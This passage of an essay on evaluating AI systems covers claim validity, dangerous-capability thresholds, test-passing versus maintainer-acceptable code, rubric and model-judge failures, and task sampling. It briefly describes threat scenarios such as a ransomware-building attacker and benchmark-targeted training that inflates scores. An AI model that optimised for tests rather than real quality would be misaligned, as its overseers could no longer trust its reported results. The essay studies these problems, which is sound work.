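They apply this to GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Like Burnham, they treat a high score as fairly direct evidence of how well a model answers similar questions, though they note that GPQA may leave out some topics. To claim that a model can answer scientific questions in general, an evaluator needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other tests, such as real graduate exams. To claim that it can reason in general, the evaluator needs much more evidence, including that GPQA scores correlate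 with other measures of reasoning and don't mainly reflect memorised knowledge.

Suppose a vendor tells the retailer that its agent does very well on GPQA, so it reasons well and will therefore apply the returns policy well. Both inferences need support, and the second requires a theory of how abilities relate to one another and to observable behaviour. Psychologists call such a theory a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues say that one often does not exist for AI systems.

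The retailer can avoid the problem because its claim is about a criterion, correctly settled refunds. A test that reliably predicts those is useful even if nobody agrees on what ability it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues take this view from the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who rejected the idea that construct validity covers every other kind of validity.

The framework can also be used in reverse, to work out which claims an existing score can support. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces this to three questions for policymakers: what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Answering the third takes judgement, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective. For decisions, they recommend setting the acceptable risk in advance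 and requiring stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, so the same evidence can justify going ahead in one setting but not in another.

### Starting from a danger

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have to work out the decision and the danger together. Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for governments and AI organisations, recommends four steps in Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*:

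1. Define the decision process that the results will feed into, such as whether a laboratory may release a model.
2. Identify the threats and specify risk scenarios. One of its threats is that developers with no security background could build attack tools. A matching scenario is a talented developer who uses language models to write ransomware quickly and sells it to criminals.
3. Derive the critical capabilities, meaning the skills that would make the most difference to an attacker. They may be bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, or skills that let an attack grow.
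4. Set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

Irregular wants a threshold that is reasonably convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts who see the results will mostly agree on whether the model has crossed it. It considers clarity crucial because disagreement does less damage while people are designing a test than after they have a result. Once a model has failed, its developer has a strong reason to argue that the threshold was wrong.

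This method's weak point is its list of scenarios, which includes only threats that somebody has thought of. Irregular accepts that a complete list is often unfeasible and advises revising it as the suite develops. Percentages also mean little without a scenario. Irregular says in the second part of its guide that the threat determines whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous. One success in twenty may be enough for an attacker who can try many times, but not for one who gets a single attempt.

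The retailer could use the same steps. In one scenario, a customer might find wording that gets refunds for goods nobody bought, and post it online. The critical ability would be checking that an order exists, and the head of customer service would set a separate threshold for it.

### Directions and certificates

Koyejo's essay *Compass and certificate*, from Stanford's AIMS Lab, distinguishes between using a score to see whether a system is improving and using it to show that the system is ready. The direction in which the score moves must be reliable for the first use, and its level must be reliable for the second. In 1967, the philosopher Michael Scriven made a related distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they develop it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished thing.

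A score can be good for one use and bad for another. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and others built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The old scores were therefore a good guide for picking the best model, but much too high as estimates of accuracy on new photographs.

Rankings can also be unreliable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as the school grades of 15-year-olds. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers redrew the test set at random from the evaluation data, the winning model for grades changed more than half the time. All the models performed poorly, so small differences between them were partly luck. Koyejo adds that training aimed at a particular benchmark can also distort the ranking. Anyone using a score as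 a direction therefore needs evidence that the ranking holds under the changes that matter to them.

The mistakes also affect different people. A developer that misreads a score usually wastes some of its own time. When an unready system passes a release test, the harm often falls on people who had no part in the testing. Koyejo argues that regulators are in the hardest position. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a trial first, but a regulator often has to act after the fact or rely on public, standardised evidence gathered in advance. Developers will also optimise for whatever threshold the regulator writes into a rule.

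The retailer risks relying on a score whose use has changed without anyone noticing. The agent's developer might run a test every week to check whether its latest changes helped, then print the best result in a brochure as evidence that the agent is ready to work alone.

### What practitioners use benchmarks for

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They all used benchmarks to compare models with each other, but few treated a score as an absolute measure.

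Researchers were mostly content with a better score, since it could be enough for a paper. People in product and policy generally wanted more evidence before making a substantial decision, and many were building their own tests. One engineer gave the example of models scoring 70 to 80% on a benchmark of legal work. A user can't tell from that score whether a model is good enough to rely on, and would also need to know whether human lawyers score 60% or 99%.

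A poor benchmark score was more likely to stop a model than a good one was to get it released. One research engineer called a very bad score a "hammer blow" to a project. But a software developer said he had never known anyone to launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark.

The asymmetry is often reasonable. If an agent can't read a simple returns policy, it will fail at the full job, whereas an agent that can read one may still fail for many other reasons. But we can safely infer failure from a low score only when the test measures something the job requires and the agent had a fair chance to show it.

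The study is small and relies on what people said about their own work. Hardy and colleagues found some participants through other participants and social media, and nearly all of them were men. The interviews are also two years old, from September 2024. They are good evidence that these uses exist, but weak evidence of how common each one is.

### Five purposes

The same test rarely serves all of the following purposes equally well.

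| Purpose | What the score has to show | What this requires of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Which candidate will work best for this buyer, and whether any is good enough | The buyer's own kinds of cases, each candidate set up as the buyer would run it, and enough cases to separate the leaders |
| Guiding development | Whether a change made the system better | The same conditions before and after, a low cost per run, and room for scores to rise |
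| Forecasting effects on work | What will happen to output, hours or jobs when people use the system | Evidence that links scores to results at work, including the time people spend checking and correcting |
| Ruling out a danger | That the system can't do a specified harmful thing | A threshold tied to a risk scenario, and a serious attempt to get the system to succeed |
| Meeting a legal duty | Whether the system meets the condition that the law sets | The measure that the law names, a procedure that others can repeat, and resistance to tuning for the test |

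If the retailer has already decided to buy an agent, it only needs to know which one is best. If it might keep its clerks instead, it also needs to know whether the best agent is good enough.

Forecasting how AI will affect work requires evidence that most benchmarks don't collect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Meimandi and others that found evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. The problem was which aspects of performance those evaluations measured. An agent could settle 97% of test requests correctly and still save the retailer no time if a clerk has to reread every conversation to find the other 3%.

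Someone with a legal duty may not get to choose the measure or the threshold. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher class have significantly more obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification could become meaningless, and give a false sense of security, if the benchmarks don't capture the risk. A developer may need one decision statement about whether its model falls into the legal class and another about whether the model is actually dangerous, because a score that settles the first question doesn't necessarily settle the second.

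### The case for general-purpose benchmarks

Nobody could afford a separate test for every decision, though the argument so far seems to favour one. Salaudeen and colleagues call it intractable to create a tailored evaluation for each claim. If a good benchmark costs £200,000 to build and a thousand firms use it, each firm's share is £200, too little for the retailer to build much of a test of its own.

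General benchmarks also give people a common reference. One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that his job would be impossible without such benchmarks, because everyone in the field knows they are measuring the same thing. The rankings sometimes carry over to other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which 16 models trained on ImageNet kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. They argue that scores for broad capabilities can be useful for general-purpose language models too, since testing every use isn't feasible, but they think such scores need better theory behind them.

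The case is strongest when the user only needs a shortlist. The retailer could use public scores to cut twelve agents to three and then test those three on its own requests. If the public benchmark leaves out what matters most for refunds, such as refusing a customer who keeps insisting, the best agent for the job might be among the nine the retailer dropped. With little extra work, the retailer could check for this by testing one of those nine too, and reconsider the shortlist if that agent beats the other three.

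The head of customer service can't tell from a public ranking whether any agent's error rate is below the 5% threshold in her shop, because nobody measured it there.

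## Defining good performance and how to score it

The retailer's 5% threshold was based on an average cost of £50 per wrong decision, but some mistakes are much worse than others. Before choosing any test requests, the retailer has to define good performance: what counts as success, who judges it, how much each kind of error matters, and how reliable the agent has to be.

Good performance should be defined before the tasks are written because the definition determines what the tasks must contain. Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle 31 days after delivery, and the policy allows 30. The test needs only the dates and the policy if success means following the policy, but if success means doing what an experienced clerk would do, it also needs the customer's history, and somebody has to ask experienced clerks what they would do. The finance manager may count a goodwill refund as an error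 and the head of customer service may count it as a success, so they should settle this before anyone writes an answer key.

If the retailer wrote the tasks first, it would probably pick requests with an obvious right answer, and good performance would come to mean getting those right. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter objects to the same habit among language model developers. He works on AI tools for patients and has repeatedly seen models write things that upset them. A journalist suggested that people regard emotional sensitivity as less important because standard benchmarks can't assess it. Reiter calls this circular, because the lack of interest then discourages people from building a benchmark for it.

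An average success rate is also a poor measure of reliability. An agent that is right 90% of the time might fail at random on any request, or it might always fail on one recognisable kind of request and never on the others. In the second case, the retailer could send that kind to a clerk. As with attackers, it also matters whether customers can try again. If the agent has an independent 10% chance of paying a false claim on each attempt, a customer who submits the claim five times has a 41% chance of getting the money (1 − 0.9⁵).

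### How often benchmark builders define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how published benchmarks define and score good performance. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what its tasks were, how it scored them and what its authors claimed.

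Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the articles (78.2% × 52.2%) gave a widely agreed definition.

Scoring was mostly simple. Exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one, was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used any human ratings, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

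Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for the tasks appearing in models' training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. If the phenomenon's definition is contested, they advise designers to state which definition they use and what it leaves out.

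Bean and colleagues illustrate the advice with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its creators attribute the difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues would assess the effect of each. A model can also fail because of arithmetic errors, so they suggest letting it answer with an expression such as "3 × 14 + 5", which the scorer then evaluates. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want more clarity when people use the results as evidence of logical reasoning.

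The percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same article, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, the retailer's problem is easier than the one most of these authors faced, because the people who will act on the score need to agree on what good customer service is, but researchers everywhere don't.

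### Two agents, two winners

Suppose the retailer's American branch gets 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 7,000 are routine, 2,500 need judgement, and 500 are disputed, meaning the customer has already challenged a decision. A wrong decision costs $20 on a routine request, $60 on one that needs judgement, and $300 on a disputed one, where the customer may go to the bank or to court. The branch has tested two agents, A and B.

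| Kind of request | Requests | Cost of an error | A succeeds | A's errors | A's loss | B succeeds | B's errors | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | $20 | 96% | 280 | $5,600 | 90% | 700 | $14,000 |
| Needs judgement | 2,500 | $60 | 80% | 500 | $30,000 | 84% | 400 | $24,000 |
| Disputed | 500 | $300 | 40% | 300 | $90,000 | 70% | 150 | $45,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 89.2% | 1,080 | $125,600 | 87.5% | 1,250 | $83,000 |

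Agent A handles 6,720 + 2,000 + 200 = 8,920 requests correctly, or 89.2%. Agent B handles 6,300 + 2,100 + 350 = 8,750, or 87.5%, so A is better by this count.

Multiplying each agent's errors by their cost reverses the order. A loses $5,600 + $30,000 + $90,000 = $125,600 a month, and B loses $14,000 + $24,000 + $45,000 = $83,000. B makes 170 more mistakes than A, but most of B's mistakes are cheap. Disputed requests are 5% of all requests but account for 72% of A's loss.

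B's win doesn't mean the branch should use it. Suppose a clerk costs $2 per request and gets 2% of each kind of request wrong. Clerks would then cost the branch $20,000 a month in pay and $8,800 in errors. The total, $28,800, is about a third of B's loss.

Another option is to give A the routine requests and leave the rest to the clerks, which would bring the monthly total to $17,600. On routine requests, A costs $5,600, while the clerks cost $14,000 in pay and $2,800 in errors. The split only works if somebody can sort the requests beforehand. Each disputed request that ends up with A costs $180 on average (60% × $300), instead of about $8 with a clerk, so roughly 65 such mistakes a month would wipe out the $11,200 saving.

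These costs are the retailer's own. A customer wrongly refused a refund also bears a loss, and the $20 may not cover it. The table combines wrongful refusals with wrongful payments, so the branch would have to record them separately to count that loss.

### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

A scorer approximates the definition of good performance. A program that compares the agent's payment with the correct amount is consistent and costs little to run, but it would pass an agent that paid correctly and also promised the customer an unauthorized gift.

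Software is a good place to study the gap because people can both test code automatically and read it. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR scored the agent's work automatically, using hidden tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

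METR's staff then read the agent's work on 15 of the tasks and judged that every piece needed substantial changes before the project could use it. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests did not detect. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair these four. The original work had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent might have saved a developer some time, which neither measure reflects.

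The sample is very small. If half of all test-passing solutions were acceptable, four failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the people who run the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

METR (2026) fixed several of these problems in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real coding problems from 12 open-source projects. It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the projects to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. METR asked the maintainers whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project), without telling them whether a model or a person had written it.

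The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 to 43 points, so no standard discount can be applied to a test score.

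The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The review also differed from normal practice, because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

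Figures from ordinary use look better. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 71% of the changes coding agents submitted to GitHub projects were merged, with rates ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because people probably gave the agents work that suited them, reviewers could ask for revisions, and many of the changes, such as edits to documentation, were easy to accept.

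A merge is also only a proxy for working code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to fix performance problems. Only one in nine included a test of the relevant performance property. For most merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

### Rubrics

When no program can check the work, evaluators often write a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points for each. OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench is a prominent example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). The model under test writes the next reply. A second model, GPT-4.1, is used to check whether the reply meets each criterion that physicians wrote for that conversation (HTN, 2025). The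 score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can lose points for doing something harmful.

The weights are part of the definition of good performance. Suppose the retailer gives 8 points for paying the right amount, 4 for explaining the decision and 4 for telling the customer how to appeal. An agent that pays the right amount but does neither of the other two things scores 8 out of 16, the same as an agent that pays the wrong amount but explains the decision and how to appeal. If the retailer thinks no explanation can make up for a wrong payment, it should make the right payment a condition of passing and use points only for the rest.

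Average scores can also hide unreliable performance. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing information.

Rubrics mainly catch the errors that their writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single error into each of a set of model-written answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. One error multiplied a dose by a hundred. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

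The most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original won, counting a tie as half a win, so a useless rubric would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. HealthBench scored 0.599. Ties were still the most common result when each of two other models was used as the grader. The main weakness was therefore what the criteria covered. When a criterion asks for "accurate information" instead of naming a specific fact to check, the score depends on the grader's own knowledge of what is accurate.

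Adding criteria helps only if they concern the right facts. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error they had inserted, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. But these criteria told the grader what to look for, and the grader also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, particularly recent ones. Because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, the results don't measure how often a model makes such errors by itself, but they do show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains no serious mistake. The retailer could therefore have a clerk read some of the conversations without the rubric and report anything that looks wrong.

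### Models as judges

A model that grades other models, or judge, is cheap enough to run on every conversation, but the retailer has to check its verdicts against people's first. The rate of agreement is a poor measure for this. In the retailer's earlier test, 12 of 400 decisions were wrong, so a judge that approved everything would agree with the human grader 97% of the time and catch none of the errors. Researchers therefore often use balanced F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two verdicts. This judge would score about 0.49.

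Agreement between human graders is a useful standard for judging model graders. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians grade the same 911 items and used the balanced F1 between them, 0.756, as a reference line for candidate graders. Among the candidates that passed its non-inferiority test, it preferred a model that ran in the researchers' own laboratory, then the cheapest. When the grader and a model under test came from the same developer, it also reported that model's rank under a second grader, because a grader may favour answers that resemble its own.

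A judge that is too strict may still rank models correctly if it is equally strict with every model, but its scores can't show whether any of them is good enough. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical models, compared GPT-5.1 as a judge with one that the benchmark's developers had aligned with physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models compared.

The more dangerous fault is leniency towards work that looks right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen and Zhang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Stronger tests classed 55 of the patches as wrong. The models reviewed better at higher effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, but no model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting.

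Suppose the retailer's judge missed 45% of wrong decisions and never rejected a right one. An agent with a true error rate of 9% would then have a measured error rate of 4.95%, just below the 5% threshold. If the retailer knew that its judge caught only 55% of wrong decisions, it could correct the measured rate by dividing it by 0.55. To find out how many the judge catches, the retailer needs a set of decisions that people have already marked as wrong, including some that look plausible.

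Those marks also have to be sound, because measuring a judge's mistakes requires a clear definition of what counts as a mistake. Shen and Zhang found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required what the stronger test checked, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them.

A model can reasonably serve as judge if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, catches the errors that matter most, and doesn't favour one of the systems under test. The retailer should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge or the kinds of requests.

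### When people disagree about quality

Experts often disagree about what good work is, which might make any definition seem arbitrary. METR's maintainers turned down 32% of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion, and found that the physicians were divided on 22.5% of the cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a modest standard given how often they disagreed.

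However, some disagreement comes from badly specified cases, and designers can reduce it. Physicians split 28.0% of the time when the conversation had missing context or ambiguous wording. They split 13.4% of the time when the uncertainty was purely medical, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. The retailer's graders would probably disagree less about the kettle if the test gave them the delivery date. Clearer cases won't remove most of the disagreement, since the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation. Nearly all the cases had only two physicians, too few to show whether one of them held an unusual view.

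Where disagreement remains about what counts as good performance, evaluators can report the results under several definitions and see whether the ranking changes. The ranking of the two refund agents depends on the measure.

| Definition of good performance | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 89.2% | 87.5% | A |
| Average of the success rates on the three kinds | 72.0% | 81.3% | B |
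| Success rate on the worst kind | 40% | 70% | B |
| Monthly loss from errors | $125,600 | $83,000 | B |

The branch can test the monthly loss further by changing the costs. The $300 for an error on a disputed request may be a guess, but B has the smaller loss as long as that cost is above $16 and the other two stay fixed. Nobody is likely to think that such an error costs less than a routine one, so the branch can prefer B over A for the whole job without agreeing on the exact figure.

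In its second study, METR tried a looser definition, under which a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results stayed about the same, so it doesn't depend on how strict the maintainers were about the last details.

The order of the models was less stable. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5 came second of the five models when judged by the tests, with 39 minutes, but joint last when judged by the maintainers, with 2 minutes. These estimates are noisy, and METR draws no firm conclusion from them about trends. Even so, a buyer who wanted code that maintainers would accept couldn't safely use the test ranking to choose between GPT-5 and the models near it.

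When the ranking changes like this, more test cases won't settle which agent is better, because the definitions reward different things. The people who will use the score have to choose the definition that fits their decision. As with thresholds, they should choose before they see any results. Otherwise, a manager who already prefers agent A could report only the first row of the table.

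## Choosing and weighting the tasks

The American branch's estimates of monthly loss depend on how well each agent handles each kind of request and how often each kind arrives. A test can supply the success rates, but only if its tasks resemble the requests the agent would face.

### Describing the population

The population is all the cases the evaluator wants the conclusion to apply to. To describe it, the branch has to decide what counts as one case, which months and channels to include, and how to divide the cases into strata. Strata are classes of cases, such as disputed requests, that differ in how often they occur and how serious an error would be.

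How a case is defined can change the mix a great deal. Suppose a routine request takes one message, a request that needs judgement takes two, and a disputed one takes six. Disputes that make up 5% of requests then make up 20% of messages. Staff who sampled from a list of messages would get four times as many disputes as they expected.

Once the branch has a list of requests, it should sample at random within each stratum. Staff who pick "typical" requests by hand will probably choose tidy or memorable ones. If the agent will handle requests that currently go to the telephone line, the list must include those too.

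Nobody has a complete list of the work people do, so researchers who study work in general often start from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their duties. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, argue that occupations such as law are too broad to describe what a benchmark tests, and that component tasks such as retrieving documents are too narrow. They took 12,464 O\*NET task statements about knowledge work, rewrote and clustered 8,372 of them, and had an expert panel merge the clusters into 18 work activities. They then assigned all 12,464 statements to these activities.

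| Activity | Statements | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | Drawing a supported finding from evidence |
| Administration | 1,517 | Planning and maintaining an organisation's resources or processes |
| Design | 992 | Specifying a system, plan or service to meet a goal |
| Inspection | 963 | Checking something against rules or standards |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | Diagnosing a problem and applying or recommending a remedy |
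| Record-keeping | 882 | Creating, updating or retrieving official records |
| Teaching | 814 | Helping a learner gain knowledge or skill |
| Procedure execution | 735 | Carrying out a prescribed procedure |
| Representation | 615 | Speaking or acting for an organisation or client |
| Coordination | 603 | Aligning people, timing and dependencies in shared work |
| Creative production | 543 | Making an original work to a brief |
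| Fabrication | 505 | Making, installing or maintaining a physical asset |
| Appraisal | 453 | Grading or valuing something against a standard |
| Advising | 403 | Fitting a recommendation to a particular person or case |
| Investigation | 377 | Reconstructing an event or pattern from evidence |
| Emergency response | 212 | Stabilising or triaging an urgent incident |
| Self-study | 186 | Keeping up one's own competence |
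| Rule enforcement | 30 | Applying rules of conduct or procedure |

Settling a refund is mostly inspection, because the clerk checks the request against the policy, but it also involves record-keeping and representation. A disputed request may also require investigation. The branch could use the list to see that its test covers inspection well but barely covers investigation.

The counts aren't suitable as weights because they measure how many statements O\*NET contains, not how many hours people spend on each kind of work. Analysis has 58 times as many statements as rule enforcement, but it isn't necessarily 58 times as common. Hua and colleagues call the inventory a starting point and expect others to revise it.

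### Four sources of tasks

| Source | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | The wording, mistakes and frequency of real requests | Cases that went elsewhere, facts nobody recorded, and often a reliable right answer |
| Completed projects | Real materials and a result that somebody accepted | Abandoned work, and sometimes the secrecy of the answer |
| Tasks written by experts | Rare cases on demand, with a checked answer | True frequencies, and difficulties the expert didn't think of |
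| Examinations | Agreed answers, and often human scores for comparison | Finding the relevant facts, acting on them, and dealing with other people |

Of these sources, only logs show how often each kind of case occurs, so the branch should use its logs to estimate frequencies even if it gets some of the tasks elsewhere.

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to submit work they had already finished. The main danger of using completed work is that a system finds the original answer. When METR tested an agent on real coding tasks from public projects, it had to discard several runs because the agent had found the human developer's solution online. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks, partly to keep the others out of models' training data.

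Experts can also write tasks from scratch. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), bankers, consultants and lawyers invented 33 client projects inspired by their own work and acted them out. One played the customer, others took roles such as partner or analyst, and together they produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides that an agent later has to search. This yields much more realistic clutter than an expert would write alone, but the projects are still invented, and how often a type of task appears in them doesn't reflect how often it comes up in real work.

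Exams are useful as an early check of knowledge. A medical exam question usually gives the relevant findings in a paragraph, while a doctor has to look for them. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes how medical evaluation has moved from licensing-exam questions to written conversations, simulated consultations and 300 agent tasks in an electronic health record.

The branch could combine the sources by taking routine requests from its logs and disputed ones from its case files, then asking two experienced clerks to write fraud attempts that no customer has tried yet. It should report the invented attempts separately, because it doesn't know how often they will occur.

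### What agent benchmarks sample

Builders of agent benchmarks have mostly chosen tasks from computing. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks (72,342 tasks) with the 1,016 occupations of the US labour market. They used O\*NET to build two classification trees. One divides work by domain, starting with 23 job families such as management and law. The other divides it by skill and ends in 41 activities, such as getting information.

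Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks in small batches until new ones added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every branch the task belonged to in the two trees.

Coverage is the share of a tree's branches that at least one task reaches. Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. The published domain figures are all multiples of 1/23, so they seem to count job families, and 56.5% would be 13 of the 23. Skill coverage is higher because a single task often uses several general skills.

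This measure treats a job family with one task the same as a family with thousands. OpenAI's GDPval covers 47.8% of the domain tree with 220 tasks, while the full SWE-bench covers 13.0% with 2,294 coding problems. Finding out where the effort goes also requires counting the tasks in each branch.

Wang and colleagues did this and found that the examples were heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management had 1.4% of the examples and law 0.3%, although they estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Among skills, benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely neglect interacting with other people, which most jobs require. Wang and colleagues say this is because benchmark builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to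 check.

GPT-5 gave no valid domain for about 9% of the tasks, and some tasks are ambiguous, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as computing. People checked a sample of the mappings and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time, but the main text describes two annotators and 90 examples, while an appendix describes three annotators and 20 examples from each benchmark. Errors in the mapping matter most for the smallest categories. Still, even if GPT-5 had missed half of the legal tasks, their true share would be only 0.6%, so the conclusion that benchmarks barely cover law is fairly safe.

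The percentages also depend on the sampling. Wang and colleagues took about 300 tasks each from most of the large benchmarks, so a famous benchmark counts about as much as an obscure one. Employment is the right comparison only for claims about work in general, so a firm that wants a coding agent doesn't need a benchmark that covers law.

### The bias against fuzzy tasks

Convenience also affects which tasks builders choose within a field. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check. Fuzzy tasks seldom get into benchmarks because they are hard to grade. The essay argues that they make up a larger share of long software projects than of short ones, so the long tasks in a benchmark are unlike most long work.

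The essay claims that models do much better on tasks where they can check their own progress, probably because developers can also train them on such tasks. Benchmarks would then overestimate how well models handle long projects.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The essay relies partly on anecdotes about models doing worse on tasks that people grade by hand. METR's finding that code can pass every test and still be unusable also suggests this, but METR compared two ways of scoring the same tasks, not benchmark tasks with other tasks. METR warns that it used only tasks for which the original developers had written tests, and these may have had clearer goals than most.

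The branch could easily introduce the same bias. If it dropped every request that two clerks disagreed on, it would keep mostly routine requests, and agent A's success rate would rise from 89.2% towards 96%.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests giving up some rigour and simply trying AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. *Benchmarking Real Work* has a more structured proposal, which turns finished work into test tasks:

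1. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what she wants to achieve.
2. She does the work and saves the result.
3. A model expands her rough note into full instructions and drafts conditions for grading, which she can check.
4. An agent attempts the task from the saved copy, and either a model or the engineer grades its work.

The engineer can grade quickly because she has just solved the problem herself. According to the essay, grading should take less than 5% of the time she spent making the task. If the job took her ten hours, each grading would take at most half an hour, and 20 gradings would take about as long as doing the job once.

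The method still misses work that is hard to grade, such as strategy documents and exploratory research. The essay concedes this and suggests including such work in a larger task with a clearer goal. For instance, an agent with an ambitious research goal has to set priorities, even if nobody grades them. These larger tasks can be very expensive.

The third step may also remove some of the fuzziness the method is supposed to capture. The full instructions can include choices the engineer made only while working, so the agent no longer has to work out what the goal should be. She can't know whether the agent's solution will cause trouble in six months, and projects she abandons never become tasks.

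Even so, a builder can record how fuzzy each task is, so that users could see whether a score comes almost entirely from tasks with clear answers. The essay's sequel, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, recommends describing tasks by several attributes, because the time a human expert needs probably doesn't explain difficulty well enough.

### Work people want to hand over and work that is valuable

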